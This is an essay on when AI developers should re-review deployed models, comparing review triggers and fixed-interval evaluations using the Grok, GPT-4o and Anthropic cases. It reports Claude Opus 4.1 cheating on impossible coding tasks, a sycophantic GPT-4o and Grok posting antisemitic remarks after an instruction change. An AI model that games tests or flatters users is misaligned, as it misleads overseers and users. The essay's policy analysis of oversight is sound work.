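A model's behaviour depends on its deployment setting as well as its training. In the cheating tests, Opus 4.1 cheated on the impossible coding tasks 52% of the time with minimal instructions and 18% of the time when a few sentences of instructions told it not to. The update had a far smaller effect, as the two versions of the model differed by only one percentage point on the same tasks.

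Instructions can also make a model worse. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI said in a public apology that the underlying language model had not changed. Instead, a software update that was active for about 16 hours had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and to keep its replies engaging.

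The table applies other organisations' rules to this change, to see which would have required a review.

| Trigger | Would it have covered the new instructions? |
|---|---|
| EU threshold of a third of the original training compute | No, because nobody retrained the model |
| Anthropic's former fourfold rise in effective compute | No, because it measured gains from pre-training |
| Anthropic's former six-month limit | Not at once; better prompting counted among the improvements that accumulate |
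| OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions | Probably not, since offensive posts fall far short of "severe harm" |
| OpenAI's promise to approve behaviour before each launch | Yes, if a change of instructions counts as a launch |

Even the last rule might have failed, because xAI said the old instructions had come back by accident, and nobody would have reported a change to Grok's behaviour that they didn't intend to make. A short automated test of the finished product after every software update could have caught the problem even if nobody suspected a change.

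Requiring a full review of every new instruction would be a mistake, though. OpenAI's quickest fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o was to edit the system prompt on a Sunday night. If it had needed to complete a safety assessment first, users would have had the faulty version for longer. A rule could let staff make emergency changes immediately and review them afterwards.

Permissions and filters matter as well. Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same cybersecurity safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, except that Opus 5 could look for security flaws in source code for any user. The safeguards still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often.

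Anthropic tested the safeguards before release. Still, a weaker model with a looser filter could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model with a strict one, and a trigger based only on capability would not account for this. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this by having each Risk Report describe noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous report. That review comes after the change, so it can limit how long a mistake lasts but can't prevent it.

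### The cost of retesting

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a stricter evaluation schedule than later versions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside critique, quotes the original promise to evaluate models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Anthropic found it hard to test its models well every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations finished three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In October 2024, the company doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

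This argument is stronger than a complaint about expense, because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability that a careful test would find, which may leave the developer overconfident. In a reply to the critique, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team conceded that the evaluations had significantly underestimated what the models could do, but thought the models were far enough below the danger thresholds for the risk to be low (*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). That margin shrinks as models improve, so this defence works much better for the 2024 tests than for hurried tests on later models.

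The critic objected mainly to the wording of the new rule. Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment. The critic wanted it to promise a full assessment at least every six months. The difference is small if the checks are frequent, but if nobody checks for two months, eight months could pass between assessments.

OpenAI argues for quicker tests because it can now develop and release better models more often. Frequent releases also burden the outsiders who check them. The blogger thezvi published a full review of the Opus 4.7 safety report on 20 April 2026 and soon had the 244-page Opus 4.8 report to read, so the blogger concentrated on what had changed. This is a sensible way to save time, but a reader who looks only at the latest differences could miss a gradual change, just as a hospital can.

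### Assessment at fixed intervals

A review every few months works even if nobody recognises that something has changed. It covers new instructions, altered filters and a series of small updates. It can also pick up new uses of a model that nobody has modified. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In surgical terms, patients had started using the treatment for a new indication, which would not have triggered a retest under a rule based on changes to the model.

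The drawback of six-monthly reviews is delay. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, so a six-monthly review would almost certainly have missed it. If a harmful update is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, it will be in use for three months on average before the next one. OpenAI was making a major update to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, so there would often have been two or three between reviews. If a review had then found a problem, OpenAI could not have told from the result alone which update caused it.

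Anthropic's current policy combines both approaches. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so if the reports are six months apart, a model released just after one report's cut-off date could be missing from published reports for nearly seven months. Until then, outsiders would have to rely on its system card, unless the model was capable enough to require a separate analysis.

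A fixed interval also works best when models change at a steady pace. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If the rate of AI progress doubled, six months would bring as much change as a year used to. Anthropic's policy treats such a doubling as a threshold for much stronger precautions if AI research tools are plausibly responsible for much of it. Anthropic could compensate by publishing a Risk Report every three months, but in 2024 it gave up a three-month interval for its evaluations because that left too little time to do them properly.
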